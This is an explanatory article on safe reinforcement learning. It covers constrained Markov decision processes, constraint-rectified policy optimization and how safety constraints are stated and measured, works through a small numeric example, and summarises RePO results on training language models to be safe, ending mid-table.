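# Enforcing Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning by Rectifying Policies After Violations

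## Learning a policy under limits on cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds one or more costs, which measure things the designer wants to keep rare or small, and sets a fixed limit on each. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) name self-driving cars, cellular networks and robot control among the tasks that need such limits. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), raises the reward while every cost is within its limit and otherwise reduces a cost that exceeds its limit.

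A cost can be anything the designer can measure at each step. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move and used the torque each robot applied to its joints as the cost, because they wanted the motors to last longer. In such tasks, designers commonly subtract the torque from the reward with some coefficient, but the coefficient is hard to choose. Tessler and colleagues point out that a value that works well for one robot may fail badly for another. With a limit, the designer states directly how much torque is acceptable.

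### States, actions and discounted totals

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action in each state.

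Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give a simple example of a queue, taken from Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. A single server works through a waiting line with room for a fixed number of customers, and the state is the number of customers in the line. In each time slot the agent sets the probability that the server finishes a job and the probability that a new customer joins. Longer lines mean more delay, but faster service raises the service cost, and admitting fewer customers reduces throughput, which counts as a second cost. The agent has to minimise total delay while keeping each cost under its bound.

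These processes have no fixed end, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the expected discounted total of a policy is

J₀(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E denotes the average over the random choices of the policy and the random moves of the environment. When no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). At a discount of 0.9 this ceiling is 10. Gattami and colleagues use the same sum in the other direction: a constant amount of (1−γ)δ at every step adds up to a total of δ. Any limit on a discounted total therefore has an equivalent amount per step.

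### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has the same states, actions and rewards, plus one or more costs. Each cost has its own expected discounted total, J₁(π), J₂(π) and so on, which follows the formula above with costs in place of rewards. Each also has a fixed limit, c₁, c₂ and so on. The problem is to

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ cᵢ for every constraint i.

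A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits. Each limit applies to the average over all possible runs, so a single run may exceed it. Researchers also use stricter definitions of a constraint.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as one of the most popular ways to state a safety problem, and attributes its popularity to the close match between the total cost and the total reward. Both are expected discounted sums, so any procedure that estimates or improves one works for the other. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still starts from the same problem, with a single cost. Xu and colleagues write d for the limit, while Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, require the expected total of a "utility" between 0 and 1 to be at least b. The two versions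 are equivalent, because if the cost at each step is one minus the utility, a minimum of b on total utility becomes a maximum of 1/(1−γ) − b on total cost.

Many methods, including that of Tessler and colleagues, give the constraint a non-negative Lagrange multiplier λ and maximise J₀(π) − λ(J₁(π) − c) instead of J₀(π). The constraint then acts as a penalty with weight λ, which these methods raise while the cost is over the limit and lower while it is under.

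### A running example

The smallest useful CMDP has one state and two actions. The action "fast" gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The action "slow" gives a reward of 0.2 and has a cost of 0. Both lead back to the same state, the discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected total cost is 3.

Since there is only one state, the probability p of choosing "fast" fully describes a policy. The expected reward at each step is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2, or 0.2 + 0.8p. The discounted sum multiplies this by 10, so the expected total reward is 2 + 8p. The expected cost is p at each step and 10p in total. The limit requires 10p ≤ 3, so p ≤ 0.3. Total reward grows with p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.3 and an expected total reward of 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4.

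| Probability of "fast" | Expected total reward | Expected total cost | Feasible (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | No |

The best policy has to randomise. Of the only two deterministic policies, "always fast" breaks the limit by a wide margin, and "always slow" earns less than half of what the mixture earns. Gattami and colleagues note that a constrained Markov decision process may have no deterministic optimal policy, although an unconstrained one always does.

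The best policy also lies exactly on the limit. Any increase in p makes the policy infeasible, and any decrease reduces the reward. An algorithm that searches for this policy with imperfect cost estimates will therefore tend to end up slightly above or below the limit.

### The action-value function

To improve a policy, the agent needs to compare individual actions, which it can't do with only a total for the whole policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of reward or cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. There is one such function for the reward, Q₀, and one for each cost, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Each Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward or cost plus γ times the expected total from the next state onwards.

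In the example with p = 0.3, the relation gives Q₀(fast) = 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 and Q₀(slow) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.16. For the cost, Q₁(fast) = 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and Q₁(slow) = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. "Fast" yields 0.8 more reward than "slow" and 1 more cost. These gaps are the same at every p, because both actions return the agent to the same state and the future terms cancel. In larger problems the gaps change as the policy changes, so the agent has to evaluate the policy again after each update.

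The agent normally does not know the transition probabilities, so it must estimate Q from experience. In the tabular version of CRPO, Xu and colleagues do this by temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates and updates one after each step. It computes a target by adding the reward or cost it just observed to γ times the current estimate for the next state and action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target. With enough repetitions, the table approaches the true Q.

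### Softmax policies in the tabular setting

The strongest results on rectification concern the tabular setting, in which there are finitely many states and actions and the policy has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for each pair. A softmax policy turns these parameters into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Any real numbers yield valid probabilities, so an algorithm can change the parameters freely without having to check that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Only the differences between the parameters of a state matter. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the policy as it was.

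In the example, the best policy favours "slow" over "fast" by 7 to 3, so the parameter for "fast" must be ln(7/3), about 0.85, below the parameter for "slow". A deterministic policy is harder to express, because a softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*).

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the expected total reward is in general not a concave function of the policy parameters θ, and Ding and colleagues show that the set of parameters that satisfy a constraint need not be convex. The standard theory of convex optimisation therefore does not guarantee that small improving steps lead to the best feasible policy. Proving that they do requires an argument specific to these problems.

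### The natural policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected total fastest. For a softmax policy, Agarwal and colleagues give the slope with respect to θ(s, a) as a product that includes the probability π(a|s), so an action that the policy rarely takes has a small slope even if it is very good. In the example, the slope of the total reward with respect to the parameter for "fast" is 8p(1 − p), which is 1.68 at p = 0.3 but only about 0.08 at p = 0.01, although "fast" has the same advantage over "slow" in both cases.

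The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, corrects for this. It measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities, where the ordinary gradient measures it by the change in parameters. Technically, it multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, a table of numbers that records how sensitive the action probabilities are to each parameter. (A pseudoinverse does the work of an inverse for matrices that have none.) For a tabular softmax policy the result is remarkably simple. To increase the reward with step size α, the agent updates every parameter by

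θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + (α/(1−γ)) Q₀(s, a).

To reduce a cost i, the update subtracts (α/(1−γ)) Qᵢ(s, a) instead. It no longer includes the probability π(a|s) or how often the agent visits the state.

Xu and colleagues use the update in this form. Agarwal and colleagues write it with the advantage, which is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q over the policy's actions in that state. Both versions produce the same policy, because the average is the same for every action in a state and the softmax cancels it. The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from the discounting. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), which studies undiscounted sums of rewards, uses the same kind of update, but the step size multiplies Q directly.

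The reward update is equivalent to multiplying each action's probability by exp(αQ₀(s, a)/(1−γ)), then rescaling so that the probabilities in each state sum to one. This shifts probability toward actions with a higher Q. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) describes how the step size matters in a similar setting where each run has a fixed length. With any finite step size, every action that was possible before the update remains possible. As the step size grows without bound, the update approaches a greedy rule that picks the action with the highest Q.

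Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a problem without constraints, this update comes within ε of the best possible total after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations, provided the values of Q are exact and the step size is not too small. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions.

In the running example, the same update pushes a feasible policy over the cost limit. With α = 0.1, α/(1−γ) = 1. From the best feasible policy, p = 0.3, a reward step adds 4.96 to the parameter for "fast" and 4.16 to the parameter for "slow". The difference between them rises by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of "fast" by e^0.8, or about 2.23, and raises its probability from 0.3 to about 0.49. Expected total reward rises from 4.4 to about 5.9, and expected total cost rises from 3 to about 4.9, well over the limit. The update does not depend on the cost, so further reward steps would take p towards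 1 and the total cost towards 10.

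## What makes a safety constraint hard

CRPO handles a single reward. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) extends it to several rewards as constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimization (CR-MOPO). The paper's "hard constraints" each have the form Jᵢ(π) ≤ cᵢ, a fixed limit on expected total cost, as in any CMDP. They are hard in the sense that the algorithm, like CRPO, does not accept a violation in exchange for more reward.

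A fixed-weight penalty allows such a trade. In the running example, suppose the designer subtracts half of the total cost from the total reward. The agent then maximises 2 + 8p − 5p, or 2 + 3p. This grows with p, so the agent chooses "fast" every time and reaches a total cost of 10.

Many researchers reserve the word "hard" for stronger requirements, and some would call the constraint in CR-MOPO soft.

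### The same limit under the name "soft"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer constraints from expert behaviour. It uses the same inequality as Gu and colleagues and calls it a soft constraint, because a policy may still take an action with a cost far above the limit, as long as this happens rarely enough to keep the average low.

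Liu and colleagues call a limit hard only when it equals the lowest cost that any trajectory (one complete run of states and actions) can have. Researchers commonly take this lowest cost to be 0. The average cost can equal the minimum only if every trajectory has the minimum cost, leaving aside trajectories of probability zero. Such a limit therefore applies to every run, although the formula constrains only the average.

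In the running example, a trajectory with only "slow" actions has a cost of 0, so a hard limit in this sense would be 0, and only the policy p = 0 would meet it. The limit of 3 is soft because some trajectories may exceed it if others stay below it. Gu and colleagues consider whether reward can make up for cost, while Liu and colleagues consider whether a low-cost trajectory can make up for a high-cost one.

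Other papers also use "hard" in different ways, so a constraint's formula is a better guide to what it requires than the word is. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a survey from control theory and robotics that distinguishes soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues call a constraint hard when it holds with probability one.

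### Limits on steps and on trajectories

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets out seven common constraints. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to the total or to each step, and to an average or to every trajectory. Let C be the discounted total cost of one trajectory, so J₁(π) is the average of C, and let Xₜ be the cost at step t. With a discount of 0.9, a total limit of 3 corresponds to 0.3 per step, which gives four versions of the limit in the running example.

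| Requirement | Condition | Does p = 0.3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 3 | Yes, E[C] is 3 |
| Expected cost at each step | E[Xₜ] ≤ 0.3 at every step | Yes, E[Xₜ] is 0.3 |
| Total cost on every trajectory | C ≤ 3 with probability 1 | No |
| Cost at each step of every trajectory | Xₜ ≤ 0.3 with probability 1 at every step | No, "fast" costs 1 |

The policy p = 0.3 meets the first two conditions together because it behaves the same way at every step. A plan that changes over time can meet the limit on total cost but break the limit per step. If the agent takes "fast" at the first three steps and "slow" from then on, its total discounted cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is under 3, but its expected cost at each of those three steps is 1, more than three times the limit per step. The limit per step is stricter because costs of at most 0.3 at every step never add up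 to a discounted total above 3.

The last condition in the table rules out "fast" altogether. According to the survey, researchers use this kind of constraint in applications like planetary exploration and medical treatment, where a single bad step can be disastrous. The threshold can change from step to step, as a speed limit changes along a road. Reduced Policy Optimization, which builds limits on individual actions into the policy, uses "hard" in a similar sense.

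### The spread of cost across trajectories

At p = 0.3 the average trajectory costs exactly 3, but individual trajectories vary a good deal. The cost at each step is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The choices at different steps are independent, so the variances add up. Discounting multiplies the cost at step t by 0.9ᵗ and its variance by 0.81ᵗ. The variance of the total is

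0.21 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.21/0.19 ≈ 1.105,

and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.05.

The distribution is roughly bell-shaped, with a slightly longer tail on the high side. It satisfies the constraint even though about 48% of trajectories have a cost above 3 and about 17% have a cost above 4.

A designer might settle for a limit that holds on most trajectories, called a chance constraint. To keep about 95% of trajectories at or below 3, the agent would have to lower p to roughly 0.15, which would reduce its expected total reward from 4.4 to about 3.2.

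Chance constraints are harder to optimise than averages, so researchers often limit expected cost instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitable choice of cost, the expected limit implies a probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent. The survey of constraint formulations gives a simple case in which, on runs of fixed length, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If the agent averages 0.01 such steps per run, it enters an unsafe state on at most 1% of runs. However, an agent that enters an unsafe state on 1% of runs and stays for 50 steps each time averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so it would fail a limit of 0.01 even though it meets the 1% target.

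Averaging over time can also make a policy look safer than it is. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with the average, over all steps, of the probability that the agent is in a safe state. A high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety in that paper's sense. An agent that is always safe for the first 99 steps and always unsafe at the hundredth has an average of 0.99.

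### A limit on every trajectory requires memory

The policies considered so far are stationary, meaning that they choose actions from the current state alone. They are poorly suited to a limit that every trajectory must meet. In the running example, four "fast" actions at the start have a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, which exceeds the limit of 3. A policy that chooses "fast" with probability p begins this way with probability p⁴, so for any p above zero, some trajectories will break the limit. The only stationary policy that satisfies the limit is therefore "always slow", with a total reward of 2.

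An agent that keeps track of its accumulated cost can do much better. It takes "fast" at the first three steps, for a total cost of 2.71. It then takes "slow" until the thirteenth step, when discounting has reduced the cost of "fast" to about 0.28, and takes "fast" once more. Its total cost is 2.99 on every run, and its total reward is about 4.39, compared with 4.4 for the best policy under the limit on expected cost. The stricter requirement reduces the reward very little in this example because the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices. It would usually reduce the reward more in an environment with random transitions.

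Castellano and colleagues prove the general point for problems in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total must stay within a budget with probability one. They give an example in which the best policy takes a damaging but rewarding action until it has used up the budget, then switches to a harmless one. No stationary policy can do this. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state, and show that a policy can then be optimal using only the original state and the remaining budget, with no other memory.

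They also calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe. For an action a in state s, they take each possible next state, find the smallest budget needed from there onwards, and add one unit if the move can cause damage. The largest of these sums is the budget that a requires. The sums don't depend on how likely each next state is, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a common one, whereas it would hardly matter under a limit on expected cost.

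### Safety of the final policy and safety during learning

All these conditions describe a single policy, but an agent runs many policies while it learns. A designer can apply the constraint to only the final policy or to every policy the agent runs. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2023) compares methods separately on safety after convergence and safety during training.

The reward step at the end of the previous section, which raised the expected total cost from 3 to about 4.9, shows the difference between ending with a feasible policy and executing only feasible ones. If the agent runs the new policy and later returns to p = 0.3, its final policy is feasible, but one of the policies it executed was not. That may be harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot will already have incurred the new policy's cost.

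Castellano and colleagues object that common Lagrange multiplier methods typically guarantee feasibility only in the limit and may violate constraints an unbounded number of times during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the opposite extreme, in which constraints must hold with probability one even while the agent is learning.

CR-MOPO has a weaker safety requirement because it allows unsafe policies during learning. Gu and colleagues let learning start from any policy, even one that breaks every limit. The algorithm keeps the policies whose estimated costs were acceptable and returns one of them at random. Algorithms that keep every executed policy safe need additional assumptions.

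### Adding up violations over learning

Between these extremes, a researcher can allow some violations during learning and measure how large they are in total. Suppose the agent runs policy πₜ in round t. The violation in that round is

vₜ = J₁(πₜ) − c,

which is positive if the policy exceeds the limit and negative if it stays below. The signed sum adds up the vₜ as they are. The sum of positive parts adds up max(vₜ, 0), so a round below the limit counts as zero.

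The two sums can be very different. Suppose an agent in the running example alternates between p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 for 100 rounds. At p = 0.5 the expected cost is 5, a violation of +2. At p = 0.1 it is 1, a violation of −2. The signed sum is 50 × 2 − 50 × 2 = 0, as if the agent had never broken the limit. The sum of positive parts is 50 × 2 = 100.

The same thing happens with reward. Researchers measure lost reward by regret, the best feasible total minus the total the agent earned. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best feasible policy, which makes its regret negative. Here the best feasible total is 4.4. The agent earns 6 at p = 0.5 and 2.8 at p = 0.1, so its regret alternates between −1.6 and +1.6.

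| Total over 100 rounds | Signed sum | Sum of positive parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the limit | 0 | 100 |
| Reward below the best feasible total | 0 | 80 |

This agent broke the limit in half of the rounds and earned little in the rest, yet it scores perfectly on the signed measures.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this effect "error cancellations" and gives guarantees for some of its algorithms only in the signed form. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) calls signed sums weak measures and lists several other papers that use them. A bound on the positive parts also bounds the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that even with a signed sum of zero, an algorithm can alternate between unsafe and overcautious episodes indefinitely.

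The signed sum is useful when the designer picks a policy at random from all the rounds, because dividing the sum by the number of rounds gives the expected violation of that pick. If the designer picks one of the 100 policies above this way, the expected cost averaged over the draw is exactly 3, but half the time the chosen policy has an expected cost of 5.

A bound on the sum of the positive parts gives more information about individual rounds. Suppose an algorithm keeps this sum below 10√K after K rounds. After 10,000 rounds the sum is at most 1,000, so at most 2,000 rounds, or 20%, can have a violation above 0.5. After a million rounds the sum is at most 10,000, so at most 20,000 rounds, or 2%, can have a violation that large. The permitted number of such rounds rises tenfold even though their share falls. Such bounds are harder to prove. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained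 MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves one that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

Even the sum of positive parts hides differences between trajectories, because it compares the limit with each policy's average cost, which lets low-cost trajectories offset high-cost ones. At p = 0.3, the policy's violation is 0. Taking the positive part for each trajectory before averaging prevents this offsetting and gives the expected value of max(C − 3, 0), which is about 0.42.

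### Safety compensation in language models

The same issue arises when developers train language models to be both helpful and harmless. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose RePO, a method that takes the positive part before averaging. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

The policy is a language model that produces a response y to a prompt x. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the pair's helpfulness as R(x, y). A separate cost model scores its harm as C(x, y), and the pair counts as safe if C(x, y) ≤ 0. Earlier methods, such as Safe RLHF by Dai and colleagues, maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average cost over all prompts at or below 0.

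Peng and colleagues call the weakness of this constraint "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. Negative costs make the problem worse, because an exceptionally harmless answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

To test whether this happens in training, they started from a model whose average cost was already below 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. In the last steps, the model trained with Safe RLHF still gave unsafe responses to about a third of the prompts in each batch of 128, while the model trained with RePO gave only a few.

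RePO requires C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt in the dataset and every response the model generates. This is equivalent to requiring that the average of max(C(x, y), 0) is zero, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, RePO maximises

E[ R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0) ].

The weight λ grows after each update in proportion to the average positive violation. It never falls, because that average is never negative. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a Lagrange multiplier, which can fall when the constraint holds with room to spare. No policy can satisfy this form of the constraint with room to spare, for the same reason.

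"Rectified" here refers to taking the positive part, max(C, 0). In CRPO and CR-MOPO, rectification means switching from the reward to a violated cost. RePO instead divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses, improves helpfulness on the safe ones, and uses a mixture of helpfulness and cost on the unsafe ones. Apart from fixed scaling factors, the mixture gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1+λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1+λ). The weight on helpfulness shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. It is 1/2 at λ = 1 and 1/16 at λ = 15, the highest value allowed in one of the experiments.

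In practice, RePO can only approximate its constraint. Peng and colleagues cap λ to keep training manageable, so the penalty for an unsafe response stays finite. A language model with a softmax output also gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so it can't satisfy the constraint exactly if any response to a prompt is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues trained two models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and with SACPO, which trains the model directly on preference data for one objective after the other. They scored responses to the dataset's test prompts with the same reward and cost models they used in training. As a second check, GPT-4o rated the safety of responses to 100 of these prompts and to four other sets of prompts.

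| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
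| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The results for Safe RLHF illustrate compensation. With Llama3.2-3B, its average cost is −6.92, well within the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe according to the same cost model. SACPO doesn't meet even the average constraint on that model, with an average cost of 4.12. RePO has the highest share of safe responses in all four comparisons, and the GPT-4o ratings suggest that this isn't merely the result of fitting the cost model used in training.

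The comparison with Safe RLHF is a weaker test of the positive part alone. Peng and colleagues treat it as an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. For Alpaca-7B, however, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that others had trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves, but RePO's policy learning rate was two and a half times as high. Some of the difference in results may come from these differences in training.

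RePO's advantage also varies with the type of prompt. When Alpaca-7B was trained with RePO, GPT-4o rated 94% of its responses safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but only 49% on prompts with misleading instructions about physical safety. SACPO did better on controversial topics, with 80.5% of responses rated safe, compared with 67.5% for RePO.

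## How rectification works, step by step

CRPO estimates the current policy's costs before every update. If any estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance β, CRPO takes a rectification step, which reduces one such cost and ignores the reward. Otherwise, it takes a reward step. The designer chooses β, the number of iterations T and the step size α.

### The algorithm

Xu and colleagues start from any policy and an empty accepted set, N₀. Each iteration then runs as follows.

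1. The agent runs the current policy πₜ and estimates its action values: Q₀ for the reward, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on for the costs.
2. It combines these values into an estimate of each expected total cost.
3. It compares each estimate with the limit plus the tolerance, cᵢ + β.
4. If every estimate is at or below cᵢ + β, it adds πₜ to the accepted set and takes one reward step.
5. Otherwise, it leaves πₜ out of the set, picks one cost whose estimate is too high, and takes one rectification step on that cost.

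After T iterations, the algorithm returns one policy from the accepted set, chosen at random with equal probabilities.

In the tabular setting, the estimate in part 2 is a weighted average of the action values,

Ĵᵢ(πₜ) = Σ ξ(s) πₜ(a|s) Q̂ᵢ(s, a),

where ξ(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s, the hats mark estimates, and the sum runs over all states and actions. In the running example with p = 0.5, Q₁ is 5.5 for "fast" and 4.5 for "slow", so the estimate is 5. This takes no further interaction with the environment, because the agent already has the table of action values.

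Both kinds of step are ordinary policy updates. The tabular version uses the natural policy gradient, but Xu and colleagues note that any other policy optimisation method could replace it.

In part 4, the algorithm first stores the policy it has just checked, then takes the reward step. This order matters because the new policy isn't checked until the next iteration, and it often fails that check.

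### A worked run

Suppose the agent in the running example starts with p = 0.5, uses a step size of 0.02 and has exact cost estimates. The limit is 3 and the tolerance is 0.2, so the algorithm rectifies whenever the expected total cost is above 3.2.

The run is easiest to follow by tracking the log-odds of "fast", ln(p/(1−p)), which equal the difference between the two softmax parameters. The natural policy gradient multiplies the action values by α/(1−γ), here 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The reward for "fast" is 0.8 higher than for "slow", so a reward step raises the log-odds by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Its cost is also higher by 1, so a rectification step lowers them by 0.2.

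| Iteration | Log-odds of "fast" | Expected total cost | Expected total reward | Accepted? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | No | Rectification |
| 1 | −0.20 | 4.50 | 5.60 | No | Rectification |
| 2 | −0.40 | 4.01 | 5.21 | No | Rectification |
| 3 | −0.60 | 3.54 | 4.83 | No | Rectification |
| 4 | −0.80 | 3.10 | 4.48 | Yes | Reward |
| 5 | −0.64 | 3.45 | 4.76 | No | Rectification |
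| 6 | −0.84 | 3.02 | 4.41 | Yes | Reward |
| 7 | −0.68 | 3.36 | 4.69 | No | Rectification |
| 8 | −0.88 | 2.93 | 4.35 | Yes | Reward |

The early policies violate the limit by a wide margin. The agent must run each one to estimate its costs, so it incurs those costs even though none of these policies can be the output. Of the nine policies it runs, only the last has an expected cost below 3.

Violations continue after the policy reaches the limit. A reward step follows each accepted policy, and every reward step shown in the table raises the cost above 3.2 again. The next four policies cost 3.27, 2.85, 3.19 and 3.54. The run then returns to 3.10 and repeats the same cycle of nine policies indefinitely, so it never settles at the best feasible policy, p = 0.3.

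Some accepted policies also exceed the limit, because the check allows any cost up to 3.2. The full cycle has five accepted policies, with costs of 3.10, 3.02, 2.93, 2.85 and 3.19. After a long run, the output therefore has about a 60% chance of exceeding the limit, though by no more than 0.2. The accepted policies average a cost of 3.02 and a reward of 4.41, close to the best feasible policy's 3 and 4.4.

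### Why the algorithm needs a tolerance

The running example would work with no tolerance (β = 0) if the cost estimates were exact, but some other problems would not. Suppose the limit were 0 instead of 3. Only "always slow" meets that limit, and a softmax policy can approach it but never reach it. With β = 0, every check would fail and the accepted set would stay empty throughout training. With β = 0.2, the algorithm accepts a policy after 20 rectification steps, when the cost has fallen to 0.18.

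The tolerance also ensures that rectification makes progress. In their proof, Xu and colleagues track the distance between the current policy and the best feasible policy π*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A rectification step on cost i shortens this distance by at least

α × (Jᵢ(πₜ) − Jᵢ(π*)),

minus an allowance for overshooting, which is proportional to α², and another for estimation error. The best feasible policy meets every limit, and the algorithm rectifies only when the estimated cost is more than β above the limit. Apart from estimation error, the difference in brackets is therefore always more than β. If β is large enough to outweigh the two allowances, each rectification step brings the policy closer to π*. The distance can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually accept a policy.

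Without a tolerance, rectification can move the policy further from the optimum. In the running example, the policy is almost optimal at a cost of 3.02. A rectification step would reduce the cost to 2.61, which is much further below the limit than 3.02 is above it.

The tolerance must also allow for estimation error. If an estimate can be off by 0.1 in either direction, a policy with a true cost of 3 may have an estimated cost of 3.1, and the algorithm could reject it if the tolerance is below 0.1. Underestimates let worse policies through. With β = 0.2, the algorithm accepts estimates up to 3.2, so an accepted policy could have a true cost of up to 3.3.

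A designer who wants a smaller tolerance therefore needs better estimates. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) shows that if the algorithm estimates the constraint from a fixed number of samples in each round, plain switching generally retains some error no matter how long it runs. For convex problems, the paper removes this error without larger samples by using momentum, which reuses information from earlier rounds. Xu and colleagues instead use more temporal-difference updates per iteration when T is larger.

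### Several violated constraints

If several costs are too high, the algorithm may choose any one of them to reduce. Adding a third action, "rough", to the running example shows what happens to the others. "Fast" has a cost of 1 of the first kind, "rough" has a cost of 1 of a second kind, and "slow" has neither. Each expected total cost has a limit of 3, and the agent starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

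| Policy | First cost | Second cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.33 | 3.33 | Rectify the first cost |
| After one step | 2.90 | 3.55 | Rectify the second cost |
| After two steps | 3.10 | 3.10 | Reward step |

The first rectification step raises the second cost, because some of the probability it takes from "fast" goes to "rough". The algorithm corrects this in the next iteration, and after two steps both costs are below 3.2.

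The algorithm can choose to reduce any cost that is far enough above its limit, because the argument about distance applies to each one. Since π* meets all the limits at once, reducing any such cost moves the policy towards π*, even if another cost rises in the meantime. This requires that at least one policy meets all the limits. If no policy can meet them all to within the tolerance, the algorithm will keep switching between costs and never accept a policy.

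### The starting policy

The starting policy does not have to be safe, because the algorithm checks it like any other policy and, if it fails, rectifies it and leaves it out of the accepted set. A worse starting policy only needs more rectification. Starting from p = 0.99, with an expected cost of 9.9, the agent in the running example would need 27 rectification steps before its first accepted policy. If the designer stopped the run before then, the algorithm would have no policy to return.

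A very cautious start has a different drawback. When p starts at 0.01, the first 25 policies all pass the check, but most of them earn much less than the best feasible policy. They stay in the accepted set, and one of them may be the output, though this is less likely in longer runs.

### What the step size and the tolerance control

The next table shows the results of repeating the run from p = 0.5 with other settings. Each run ends in a repeating cycle, which the last three columns describe.

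| α | β | Rectification steps before first acceptance | Costs of accepted policies | Average reward of accepted policies | Highest cost executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.85 to 3.19 | 4.41 | 3.54 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 5 | 2.61 to 2.93 | 4.22 | 3.27 |
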